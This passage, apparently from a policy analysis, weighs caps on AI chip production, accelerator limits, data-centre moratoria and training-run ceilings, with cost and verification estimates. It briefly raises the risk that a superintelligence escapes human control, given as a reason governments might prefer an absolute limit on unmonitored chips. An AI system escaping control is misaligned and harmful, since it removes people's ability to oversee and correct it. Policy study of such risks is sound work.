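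Verification relies heavily on precedents from arms control. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at the gates of certain factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles as they left. A chip is much easier to smuggle out than a missile, so inspectors would need to go inside, where they could recognise today's AI chips by their large memory and the circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Research would be harder to check because the main hardware companies employ about a million people, compared with perhaps 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the companies instead of individuals.

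Taiwan would be the most awkward case, because it makes most of the chips but China does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent: Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Chip inspections, unlike nuclear ones, could threaten Taiwan's largest company, TSMC. Chinese chipmakers lack its manufacturing methods, and a team that included Chinese experts might learn a lot about them from a tour of its fabs. Neutral inspectors would reduce this risk, but China would then have to trust them.

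Scher and colleagues also considered banning all new AI chips. A ban would leave fewer chips to smuggle, and if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They rejected this option because they think inspectors can track chips well enough to let people keep using existing AI. If inspectors can't, the ban is their fallback. Some inspections would still be needed to check that fabs weren't making AI chips.

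### How many chips could stay hidden?

In the early years, existing chips would be a bigger problem than secret fabs. If inspectors found 99 per cent of the 40 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 projected for the end of 2026, 400,000 would still be missing.

Some have already disappeared from view. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They expect searches for the largest data centres to go quickly, because those use as much power as a small city. These are their targets for finding clusters of different sizes:

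| H100-equivalents in one place | How hard to find | Target for registration | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | First day | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | First day | About a day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 10 days | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite hard | 100 days | 4 months |
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 2 years |

The last column shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft treaty's limit on training. A government could split 100,000 H100s among 100 sites, each drawing about 1.3 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories and office complexes use. But training one model across many sites is difficult because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. The draft would therefore restrict research on this kind of training.

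Chips also wear out, though slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days. If each one had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent would have failed in a year. At that rate, 39 per cent would still work after a decade:

chips left = starting stock × 0.91^years

A stock of 40 million chips would shrink to about 16 million. The real number could be higher, because many faults are temporary and owners can run chips less intensively, or lower, if failures become more common with age. Either way, today's chips would remain for a long time after production stopped, so governments that wanted a smaller stock would have to collect them.

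### Would hidden chips matter more if production stopped?

A reader of Plan A proposed dismantling the chip supply chain. The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little because legitimate projects would have vastly more. If the world had stopped making chips and scrapped its old ones, the same project might be the most powerful anywhere.

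In the reply's scenario, it is 2040 and talks on how to restart AI are still dragging on. Since 2030 the secret project has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100, and it is a few years from automating AI research. Nobody else has the hardware to compete. Chip wear would slow the project but not stop it. If only 39 per cent of its chips still worked, better algorithms would still give it about 4 to 40 times the effective compute it started with.

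How much this objection matters depends on which danger governments most want to prevent. If they fear that a rival will gain power over them, the rival's number of chips relative to everyone else's matters most, and scrapping the legitimate stock makes cheating more tempting. If they fear that any superintelligence will escape control, having more chips than the cheat does little to protect them, because their own systems could escape too. Scher and colleagues therefore stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

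Scrapping chips would at least make cheating easier to detect. If hardly anyone may own an AI chip, any large group of them is evidence of cheating, and inspectors don't have to work out what the chips are doing. Under a cap on new production, which lies between the two extremes, the legitimate stock would stay far larger than any secret one. That limits what a rival could gain by cheating, but inspectors would still have to monitor how people used the legal chips.

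### Is there political support?

In 2026, people in the AI industry became much more willing to discuss a slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI.

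They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for limits on chip production. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. According to experts, they appealed to government because no company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious competitors would overtake it. The same reasoning applies to chipmakers and countries.

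Amodei's more detailed proposals in November would make developers wait before using their best models for research, but would not restrict fabs. That is unsurprising, since AI companies are short of chips and their business plans depend on getting more. A company can support a rule that delays all its competitors equally, but a chip shortage would also reduce its income from existing products.

Governments have shown even less interest in restraining chip making for everyone. In 2026 the United States eased some limits on selling AI chips to China while Congress considered tighter ones on chipmaking tools, but supporters and opponents of such limits both want American companies to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. A serious accident could change that quickly, but officials would probably turn first to measures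 that work within weeks, such as shutting down large data centres.

Tracking chips has better prospects than limiting their production. It would help catch smugglers, which the US government already wants to do, and a coordinated slowdown would also need it. Scher and colleagues put it in the first stage of their plan, when the United States and China would begin recording hardware and sharing limited information about it. A government that later wanted to cap production would need the same records, and each year without them adds millions of chips to trace.

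## What would it cost everyone else who uses computers?

A freeze on chip improvement might cost other computer users a few trillion dollars for each year it delayed advanced AI. A freeze on chip output would probably cost less per year of delay, especially if governments stopped AI companies from buying up the chips everyone else needs. Both costs could be small compared with what people would lose by waiting longer for useful AI, or with the harm from an AI catastrophe.

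### Who uses advanced chips?

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its sales are a good guide to who uses them. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 68 per cent of its revenue from high-performance computing, 21 per cent from phones, and 4 per cent each from cars and small connected devices, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). High-performance computing includes processors for servers, personal computers and scientific supercomputers as well as AI accelerators, so AI's share is less than 68 per cent.

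AI takes most of the output of the production lines it relies on most. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would use just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Phones and ordinary computer processors get nearly all the rest. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was only 12 per cent, partly because it also covered 5-nanometre wafers and counted only accelerators. AI designers have also moved to the 3-nanometre node in large numbers since then.

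Phone makers used to have first claim on each new node. Apple took nearly all of TSMC's early 3-nanometre output, but the research firm SemiAnalysis projects that it will get less than half at 2 nanometres. Phone chip designers are moving to 2 nanometres in 2026 partly to avoid the crowded 3-nanometre lines, as Liu (2026) reported in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*. If governments froze process nodes, phone makers could no longer avoid crowded lines by moving to a newer node.

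Most computers also need DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that halving sales of consumer devices would free about 14 per cent of the world's DRAM, which implies that these devices use about 28 per cent. DIGITIMES forecasts in *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) that servers will use more than 60 per cent in 2027. High-bandwidth memory for AI is only about 9 per cent of total DRAM capacity on Chiam and colleagues' figures, but it takes up roughly a quarter of the silicon because each gigabyte needs more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

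*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) points out that chips also run lifts, fire alarms, traffic lights and tractors. Many of these use older kinds of chip, so a limit on the most advanced fabs would hardly affect them, though a limit on every fab would.

### How much do better chips add to growth?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites research attributing more than a third of US productivity growth since 1974 to information technology. If productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year, that share is about half a percentage point a year. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology still added significantly to growth after 2004, but less than it had between 1995 and 2004.

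Software and networks are part of that contribution, so chips account for only some of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) attributes 30.3 per cent of US growth from innovation between 1960 and 2007 to chips, and 23 per cent of all growth between 1948 and 2010 to innovation. Multiplying the two gives about 7 per cent of all growth, or 0.2 percentage points a year in an economy growing by 3 per cent. The periods don't match, and the association represents chipmakers, who have an interest in a high figure. But its measure leaves out what other industries gained by buying more computers.

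Slowing the move to new nodes would once have been very expensive. In the late 1990s the industry began doubling the number of devices on a chip every two years instead of every three. Processing prices then fell by 29 per cent a year instead of 21, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). After ten years, the same processing would have cost about three times as much at the slower rate.

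New nodes seem to save much less money now than they used to. Stanford's review finds that the cost per transistor stopped falling much around 2012, and that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking transistors have nearly disappeared. Its cost data come from a presentation by Qualcomm, a phone chip company, and end around 2016. Chips could still have become better value, since designers can do more with the same number of transistors.

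Official statistics can miss this kind of improvement. The US producer price index compares the price of the same chip at different times. Intel used to cut the prices of its older processors when better ones came out, but later kept those prices nearly flat. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the index then barely fell, even though buyers of new processors kept getting more for their money.

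Better chips also don't guarantee faster growth. Chips kept improving from 2010 to 2015, but US business productivity grew by just over half a per cent a year, according to *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017). A reasonable guess is that a freeze on new nodes would now reduce growth outside AI by about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is half the figure implied by the industry's own estimate, because new nodes save less than they used to and designers could still improve chips in other ways. The true effect could easily be three times as large, or close to zero.

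### What would science lose?

Thompson and colleagues compared performance in several fields with the computing power that people used to achieve it. They then estimated the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power:

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Average error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
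| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Computing power explains 73 per cent of the variation in the performance of weather forecasts seven days ahead. Computing power and performance both rose over time, so the correlation could be misleading. Thompson and colleagues argue that the effect is real because engineers test it directly. For example, before buying a new computer, the US weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves.

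The protein result deserves the least confidence, because the researchers read about 200 papers but could work out the computing power for only five programs, one of which they had to estimate from a similar program. The drilling result comes from a single company, BP, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable. It also looks too large. BP's computing power grew by about 70 per cent a year, which should have added ten percentage points to its success rate annually, but the researchers also estimate that drilling got harder by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's success rate should therefore have fallen by four points a year, or about 80 points in 20 years.

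The weather result is the most useful for estimating the cost of a freeze. The US agency's computing power grew by about 48 per cent a year, or sevenfold in five years. Without that growth, its three-day forecasts would be nearly 0.3°F less accurate, which is about 9 per cent of their 2017 average error of 3.0°F. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but nobody knows how much of that value depends on the last 0.3°F of accuracy.

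If chips stopped improving, the agency could still buy more of them, but it would have to pay for each improvement in its forecasts instead of waiting for computers to get cheaper. The next third of a degree would take ten times as much hardware. Some goals would become unaffordable. Forecasters would like to model the atmosphere in one-kilometre squares, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. The agency would have that much in about 19 years at the historical growth rate, but without better chips it would need roughly 2,000 times as many chips.

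AI can forecast the weather with less computing. Google DeepMind's GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute on one chip. It was trained on decades of weather records that scientists had reconstructed with conventional models, so those models are still needed. Protein research already depends on AI, since two of the five programs in the study were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Scientists in these fields would need AI chips even if governments restricted no other kind.

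### What have chip shortages cost?

The chip shortage of 2021 shows how much damage a lack of chips can do. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and when car sales recovered, chipmakers had already promised the capacity to other customers. A car can't leave the factory without all its chips, even if the missing one costs a dollar. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales. In the United States, used cars cost about 40 per cent more in January 2022 than a year earlier.

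The White House cited an estimate that the chip shortage had reduced US economic output by a percentage point in 2021. It was asking Congress for chip subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. Carmakers mostly lacked older kinds of chip, so the shortage is a better guide to the cost of limiting every fab than to the cost of limiting only the most advanced ones.

The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 is more relevant, because consumers are competing with AI companies for the same product. DRAM prices have more than doubled since the end of 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Sales reached $154.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 59.5 per cent from the first quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026). In the third quarter, they were 369 per cent higher than a year earlier (DIGITIMES, *DRAM市場3Q26營收年增369% 三星市佔38%居冠*, 2026).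 Buyers were therefore spending about $150 billion more per quarter on DRAM than the year before, which over a full year would be about half a per cent of the world's economic output.

Most of this money is a transfer from buyers to memory companies and their shareholders. The economy as a whole loses when people go without devices they would otherwise have bought. Phone brands have raised prices to cover the cost of memory and other parts, according to Wang's *AI phones could exceed half of smartphone shipments by 2027* (2026). In July, DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：2奈米導入與記憶體成本攀升 3Q26全球手機AP出貨量預估年減13%* (2026) forecast that third-quarter shipments of phone processors would be 13 per cent lower than a year earlier.

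A price rise can cost buyers much more than it costs the economy as a whole. As a rough example, suppose people normally buy 300 million phones a quarter, and a $50 price rise stops 40 million of those purchases. The buyers of the remaining 260 million phones pay $13 billion more, which goes to other people. Those who no longer buy a phone lose between nothing and $50 each, depending on how much they wanted one. At $25 on average, that comes to $1 billion, which nobody else receives.

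The shortage also limits AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027, but that memory will take 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. On these figures, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. The shortage is happening even though memory production is growing. If output were capped, prices would probably rise further and stay high for as long as demand kept growing.

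### Would ordinary people notice?

Some evidence supports Krueger's view that consumers would lose little besides AI. Chiam and colleagues describe the phone and computer markets as saturated, and Wang reports that phone brands are adding AI features to persuade people to replace their phones. A phone from 2016 could already handle messages, maps and banking with a processor several nodes behind today's.

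Critics object that medicine, finance, engineering and scientific research all depend on computing power. One compared the idea to fighting cholera by restricting the water supply. Another reader replied that the aim was to stop dangerous AI, not to shut down every computer, and that for now it would be enough to stop building more of them.

The critics' objection is much stronger against some policies than others. If chips stopped improving, hospitals and banks could keep using their current computers and buy new ones just as good. If governments closed the advanced fabs, as Krueger proposes, they could not replace worn-out servers with equivalent ones. They could do the same work on older kinds of chip, but they would need more machines and more electricity. Older fabs would also have to supply millions of extra chips, which could cause another shortage like the one that hit carmakers.

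The poorest users would probably suffer most. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a limit on chips as a kind of minimum price for processing power, which would hurt makers of cheap devices and buyers in developing countries. If memory for a phone costs $30 more, the price of a $1,000 phone rises by 3 per cent and that of a $100 phone by 30 per cent. The essay also warns that because poverty kills, any delay in economic growth causes deaths, but it doesn't estimate how many.

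Cheap technology can greatly reduce poverty without advanced chips, though. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty. M-Pesa works on the most basic phones, so a freeze on new nodes would not have prevented this, but a shortage that made those phones expensive might have.

### Could anyone benefit?

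People might keep their devices longer. Stanford's review notes that programmers in almost every field write increasingly complex software and rely on faster chips to run it. If chips stopped improving, programmers would have more reason to write efficient software, and old phones and laptops would stay useful. Making a phone usually causes more pollution than charging it, so replacing phones every four years instead of three could reduce pollution.

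Burns argues that governments should aim for "computational sufficiency", enough computing for society's needs and no more. His proposed limit on transistor density could reduce the need for cooling, but he also says past gains in energy efficiency came mainly from packing transistors more tightly. A limit might encourage engineers to find other ways to save energy, but at first it would probably slow efficiency gains. A cap on chip output would save electricity more reliably, because data centres would have fewer chips to run.

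### What would happen to Taiwan and to pensions?

TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 黃. A year of revenue at that rate would equal roughly a fifth of Taiwan's economic output, although some of the money pays for imported machines and materials. The effect on Taiwan would depend heavily on the policy. Under a cap on output, TSMC would keep its factories busy and could charge more. Under a freeze on new nodes, it would gradually lose its lead to Samsung, Intel and Chinese rivals. If governments dismantled the fabs, Taiwan would lose its most important industry and one reason for other countries to defend the island.

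Savers all over the world own shares in chip companies, often through pension funds. TSMC was worth about $2 trillion in mid-October, so if its share price halved, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion. Shares in Nvidia and ASML would probably fall too. These losses should not simply be added to the loss of economic output, because a share price is an estimate of future profits, and some of those profits would have come from customers who might otherwise have paid less. But the losses would fall on identifiable people, many of them retired, and governments might have to compensate them to get a policy passed.

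### The cost of each year of delay

The delays estimated earlier allow policies to be compared by cost per year of delay. Suppose an AI ability is five years away, and a policy takes effect at once and ends when the ability arrives. World output is about $120 trillion a year.

A freeze on chip improvement costs more each year, because every year adds to the growth that has already been lost. The total is approximately:

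total cost = ½ × yearly loss of growth × (length of policy in years)² × world output

If the freeze reduces growth by 0.1 percentage points a year and lasts 5.8 years, it costs about $2 trillion in total. It delays AI by 0.8 years, so each year of delay costs about $2.5 trillion.

Under a freeze on output, other users would still get improved chips every year if governments reserved today's supply for them. Sales of phones and computers are no longer growing much, so these users depend more on better chips than on extra ones. They might therefore lose very little, perhaps 0.1 per cent of world output annually. If AI companies could outbid them, a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the loss is 0.5 per cent, half the percentage that the White House thought the 2021 shortage cost the United States.

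AI companies would also shorten the delay by outbidding other buyers. AI uses nearly 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output, so buying all of it would give AI companies about 1.7 times their current supply from those lines. In the earlier model, the AI ability would then arrive about four months sooner.

| Policy | Length of policy | Delay | Total cost | Cost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on chip improvement | 5.8 years | 0.8 years | $2.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
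| Freeze on output, with chips reserved for other users | 9.3 years | 4.3 years | $1.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Freeze on output, with AI companies outbidding other users | 8.9 years | 3.9 years | $5.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

These figures depend on guesses about economic losses, and different guesses can reverse the ranking. If a freeze on chip improvement reduced growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year, each year of delay would cost about $0.8 trillion, less than under an output freeze without reserved supplies. But the table probably understates the cost of a freeze on improvement, for two reasons. First, designers could still improve chips in other ways under a ban on new nodes. If they kept half of their usual gains, the delay would shrink to four to five months, and each year of delay would cost nearly twice as much. Second, the cost per year of delay rises with the length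 of the policy. For an ability ten years away, it reaches about $5 trillion, while the cost per year of delay under an output freeze hardly changes.

A rule reserving chips for non-AI users would be hard to enforce, because the same processors can run ordinary software or AI, and anyone with a reserved supply could make money by reselling it. But even an imperfectly enforced rule would help phone buyers and keep AI companies from avoiding part of the limit.

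### Counting what AI itself would bring

None of these figures include the benefits of AI. A cap on output would take away some of those benefits immediately, because there would be fewer chips to run today's models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues think it would have risen more with more chips.

The benefits of more advanced AI could be far larger. Suppose it would raise world output by 10 per cent and prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then cost $12 trillion in lost output, and about 6 million people would die who could have been saved. Governments put very different values on a life, but at $1 million each, those deaths would add $6 trillion. Including the cost to other chip users, the total would be $18 trillion to $21 trillion, and it would depend little on whether quality or output was frozen.

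Delay is still worth that much if it sufficiently reduces the chance of a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the break-even point is:

required cut in risk = cost of a year's delay ÷ (number of people × value of a life)

With 8.3 billion people, the required cut is about a quarter of a percentage point. This is what it means for people with different views of the danger:

| Chance that AI kills everyone without a delay | How much of that risk a year's delay must remove |
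|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than all of it, so delay can't be worthwhile |
| 1% | A quarter |
| 10% | One-fortieth |
| 50% | One two-hundredth |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent could therefore support a costly delay even if it helped only slightly, while someone who thinks it is 0.1 per cent should oppose even a very effective one. The greater the expected benefits of AI, the more a delay must reduce the risk to be justified. If AI would double world output, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. The required reduction is much smaller if we count the future generations who would never be born after an extinction.

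The calculation also depends on people using the extra time well. Safety researchers might solve important problems in a year, or governments might agree on better rules. But if a delay only gave careless developers time to catch up, it could leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Each extra year would then be a loss, no matter how dangerous AI was.

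## Would a narrower limit on AI hardware do the job at lower cost?

A limit on AI accelerators alone would probably be enough for the first decade or so. It would stop nearly as much growth in AI compute as a limit on all advanced chips, and it would leave more factory capacity for phone and laptop chips. A broader limit would mainly help if a halt had to last so long that ordinary hardware became good enough to train dangerous AI.

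### How can regulators tell an AI chip from other chips?

An AI accelerator does much the same arithmetic as the graphics card in a gaming computer. It differs in how much arithmetic it does, how fast it reads its memory (memory bandwidth) and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect). This table compares two of Nvidia's data centre chips with its best gaming card of 2025:

| | H100 | H20 | RTX 5090 gaming card |
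|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion | 210 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.4 TB | 4.0 TB | 1.8 TB |
| Interconnect per second | 900 GB | 900 GB | 128 GB |

The first US export rule, in 2022, covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and interconnect, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had a slower interconnect. In 2023 the United States dropped the interconnect test and tightened the limit on arithmetic, but it did not limit memory speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is slower at arithmetic than a gaming card but reads its memory faster than an H100. This makes it very good at running AI models, because reading the parameters takes most of the time.

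The 2023 rule also covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia then sold a version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores.

A rule based on arithmetic alone will therefore miss some AI chips and catch some gaming cards. Regulators could do better by limiting arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect together. They would also need to stop designers from splitting a large accelerator into several small chips that each stay under the limits. The 2023 rule tried to do this by measuring performance per square millimetre of silicon.

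High-bandwidth memory is a simpler sign of an AI chip, but some AI chips don't use it. The American company Cerebras makes AI processors that hold their working memory on the same silicon, and in 2025 Nvidia announced an accelerator that uses ordinary graphics memory.

Checking whether a chip meets a definition is the easy part of a narrower limit. US rules on sales to China already require an independent laboratory to confirm that chips don't exceed their stated performance, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Scott Alexander, 2026).

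Keeping the definition up to date is harder. Nvidia's best gaming card became about three times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would match the H100 in about 2031. A limit fixed at the H100's level would then restrict gaming cards, and raising it to exempt them would let through stronger AI chips. One contributor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already expects the treaty to cover the powerful desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI.

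### Capping AI accelerators

A cap would work best if it limited the total computing power of the accelerators sold, not just their number. Based on the earlier estimates, holding production at its 2026 level would lengthen a five-year wait for some AI ability to about ten and a half years.

A limit on AI hardware alone would increase the supply of chips to other buyers, which a broad cap would reduce. AI is on course to take 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027. If a cap held AI to its 2026 share of about 60 per cent and total output stayed the same, other buyers would get about 40 per cent instead of 14, or nearly three times as much.

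Ordinary memory would become cheaper too. High-bandwidth memory takes up roughly a quarter of the silicon used for DRAM, so halving its production would leave about a sixth more silicon for ordinary memory. Advanced packaging has fewer other uses, so some of its production lines would probably stand idle.

Under a limit on AI hardware alone, governments would not need to reserve chips for phone makers, as they would under a cap on all advanced chips. The main losers would be AI companies and their customers, chipmakers' shareholders, and scientists whose supercomputers run on accelerators.

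However, chipmakers could use some of the spare capacity to make more gaming cards, and AI companies short of accelerators would buy them, so regulators would have to count gaming cards in data centres towards the cap. The spare capacity would also shrink over time, because chipmakers would build fewer new fabs if they could not sell more accelerators.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a very loose output cap. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes participating countries letting their production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown only about 2.5-fold a year, so the cap would have no effect at today's pace. It matters in the scenario because robots make production grow much faster. By 2032 in the scenario, demand for robots is so high that a permit to make one costs about $200,000. Governments could sell permits for accelerators in the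 same way and collect much of the extra profit that scarcity would otherwise bring to Nvidia.

If governments lifted a cap on accelerators, output could recover within several months to two years, according to the earlier estimates. This would be useful if the policy turned out to be a mistake, but it also means a country that left an agreement could catch up in that time.

### Stopping new data centres

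A moratorium on data centres has more political support than any limit on chip production. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a reasonable pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". At the time, PBS, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

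The prospects for a national data center moratorium improved in November, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass one (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, who may lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee next year, had threatened in July to pursue a moratorium if Democrats retook the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The committee's current Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

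The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could then veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

States can act sooner. New York's governor paused new hyperscale data centres (the largest kind) in July 2026, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor in early December.

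The national bill is stricter than its name suggests. It would stop projects already under construction as well as new ones, and ban upgrades to existing AI data centres. Without the ban on upgrades, companies could expand their compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. One is a site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the text doesn't define. The other is a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a 20-megawatt site could power about 15,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 operations in two days. That site would fall just short of the second definition, so it would be covered only if officials decided that it develops or runs AI models "at scale".

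The second definition would also cover computers that have little to do with AI. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US government uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, has liquid cooling and draws about 30 megawatts. The government would need an exemption to build a successor.

If a moratorium applied only in the United States, companies could build elsewhere. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include government approval of AI products before release and ways to share the wealth from AI with workers. Probably no country has all of them today. American chip designers would then have few places to sell new accelerators, at home or abroad, so the bill could work almost like a worldwide cap on their output. Its effectiveness would depend on whether US officials could control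 chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country.

The conditions for ending the moratorium are poorly suited to delaying dangerous AI. Congress would have to require that new data centres create union jobs, avoid raising electricity bills and not harm the environment. The government would also have to review AI products for threats to "the future of humanity", but only before their release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it inside the company.

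A new law is enough to lift a moratorium, but companies would then need about two years to build a data centre. They could shorten that delay by keeping sites and power connections ready. If foreign or domestic buyers also stockpiled chips in the meantime, AI compute could jump as soon as the buildings opened.

### A ceiling on training runs

Governments could limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model instead of restricting chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and exempt smaller runs.

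This would affect training at once. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times the ceiling. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take nearly six years before developers could train an equally good model from scratch within the limit (3^5.7 ≈ 500).

Hardly anyone outside the AI industry would lose much under a narrower limit, because people could still buy any phone or gaming card and keep using existing AI models.

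But a fixed ceiling allows more capable models every year as algorithms and data improve, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research. Developers could get around a badly written rule by continuing to train an existing model and counting only the new operations. They could also give an unchanged model more compute to reason with each time they use it. Because the stock of chips could keep growing, they could run more and more AI systems as researchers.

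A ceiling is also the easiest limit to reverse, since the chips already exist. A developer with a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. In Forethought's essay on Plan A, Tom Davidson warns that even a few days' delay in responding to a country that broke an agreement could be fatal. Every year of chip production would make that problem worse, so a ceiling works much better with a cap on accelerators.

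| Limit | Growth it stops | Others who lose | Main way around it | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced chips | Most growth in compute | Buyers of phones, computers and servers | Secret production | Up to 5 years, or longer after dismantling |
| AI accelerators | Most growth in AI compute | Scientists and AI users | Gaming cards and chips just under the limit | Several months to 2 years |
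| New data centres | New AI sites where the law applies | Builders, cloud customers and scientists | Other countries and smaller sites | Up to 2 years |
| Training runs | Size of training runs | Few | Better algorithms and more compute per use | Days or weeks |

### Could ordinary devices train a frontier model?

The best argument for limiting all chips is that accelerators may not always be necessary. If better algorithms and faster chips one day make phones and laptops good enough to develop advanced AI, a government that controls only accelerators won't be able to prevent it.

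Training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers is still a long way off. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that it would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world, linked together. Even China's government could not recruit that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than phones and computers.

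Slow connections are a large part of why it is hard to train a large model on phones. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so at least 25 phones with 8 gigabytes of memory each would have to share one copy. After each round of training, the copies normally have to exchange corrections of about the same size. H100s in one data centre can send them in a fraction of a second. Phones uploading at 10 megabits a second would each need nearly two hours to send their share, so in a run with 20,000 rounds, uploads alone would take four years. Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections hundreds of times less often, but these methods haven't brought such runs close to the frontier.

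Plan A warns that AI could make the economy grow so fast that factories would produce far more consumer hardware. It suggests that governments might need tradable production limits if output approached about twice today's level. These would cap total output and let companies buy and sell shares of the cap. Another option is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, output would not double until the mid-2030s.

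However, improvements in algorithms could matter much more than a doubling of hardware. Suppose a frontier model takes 7.5 per cent of devices today, the middle of Plan A's range, and the total computing power of consumer devices doubles in nine years, or grows by about 8 per cent a year. The share needed to train a model as good as today's best is then:

share of devices = 7.5% ÷ (yearly fall in compute needed × 1.08)^years

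With roughly 8 billion phones and computers in the world, this gives:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
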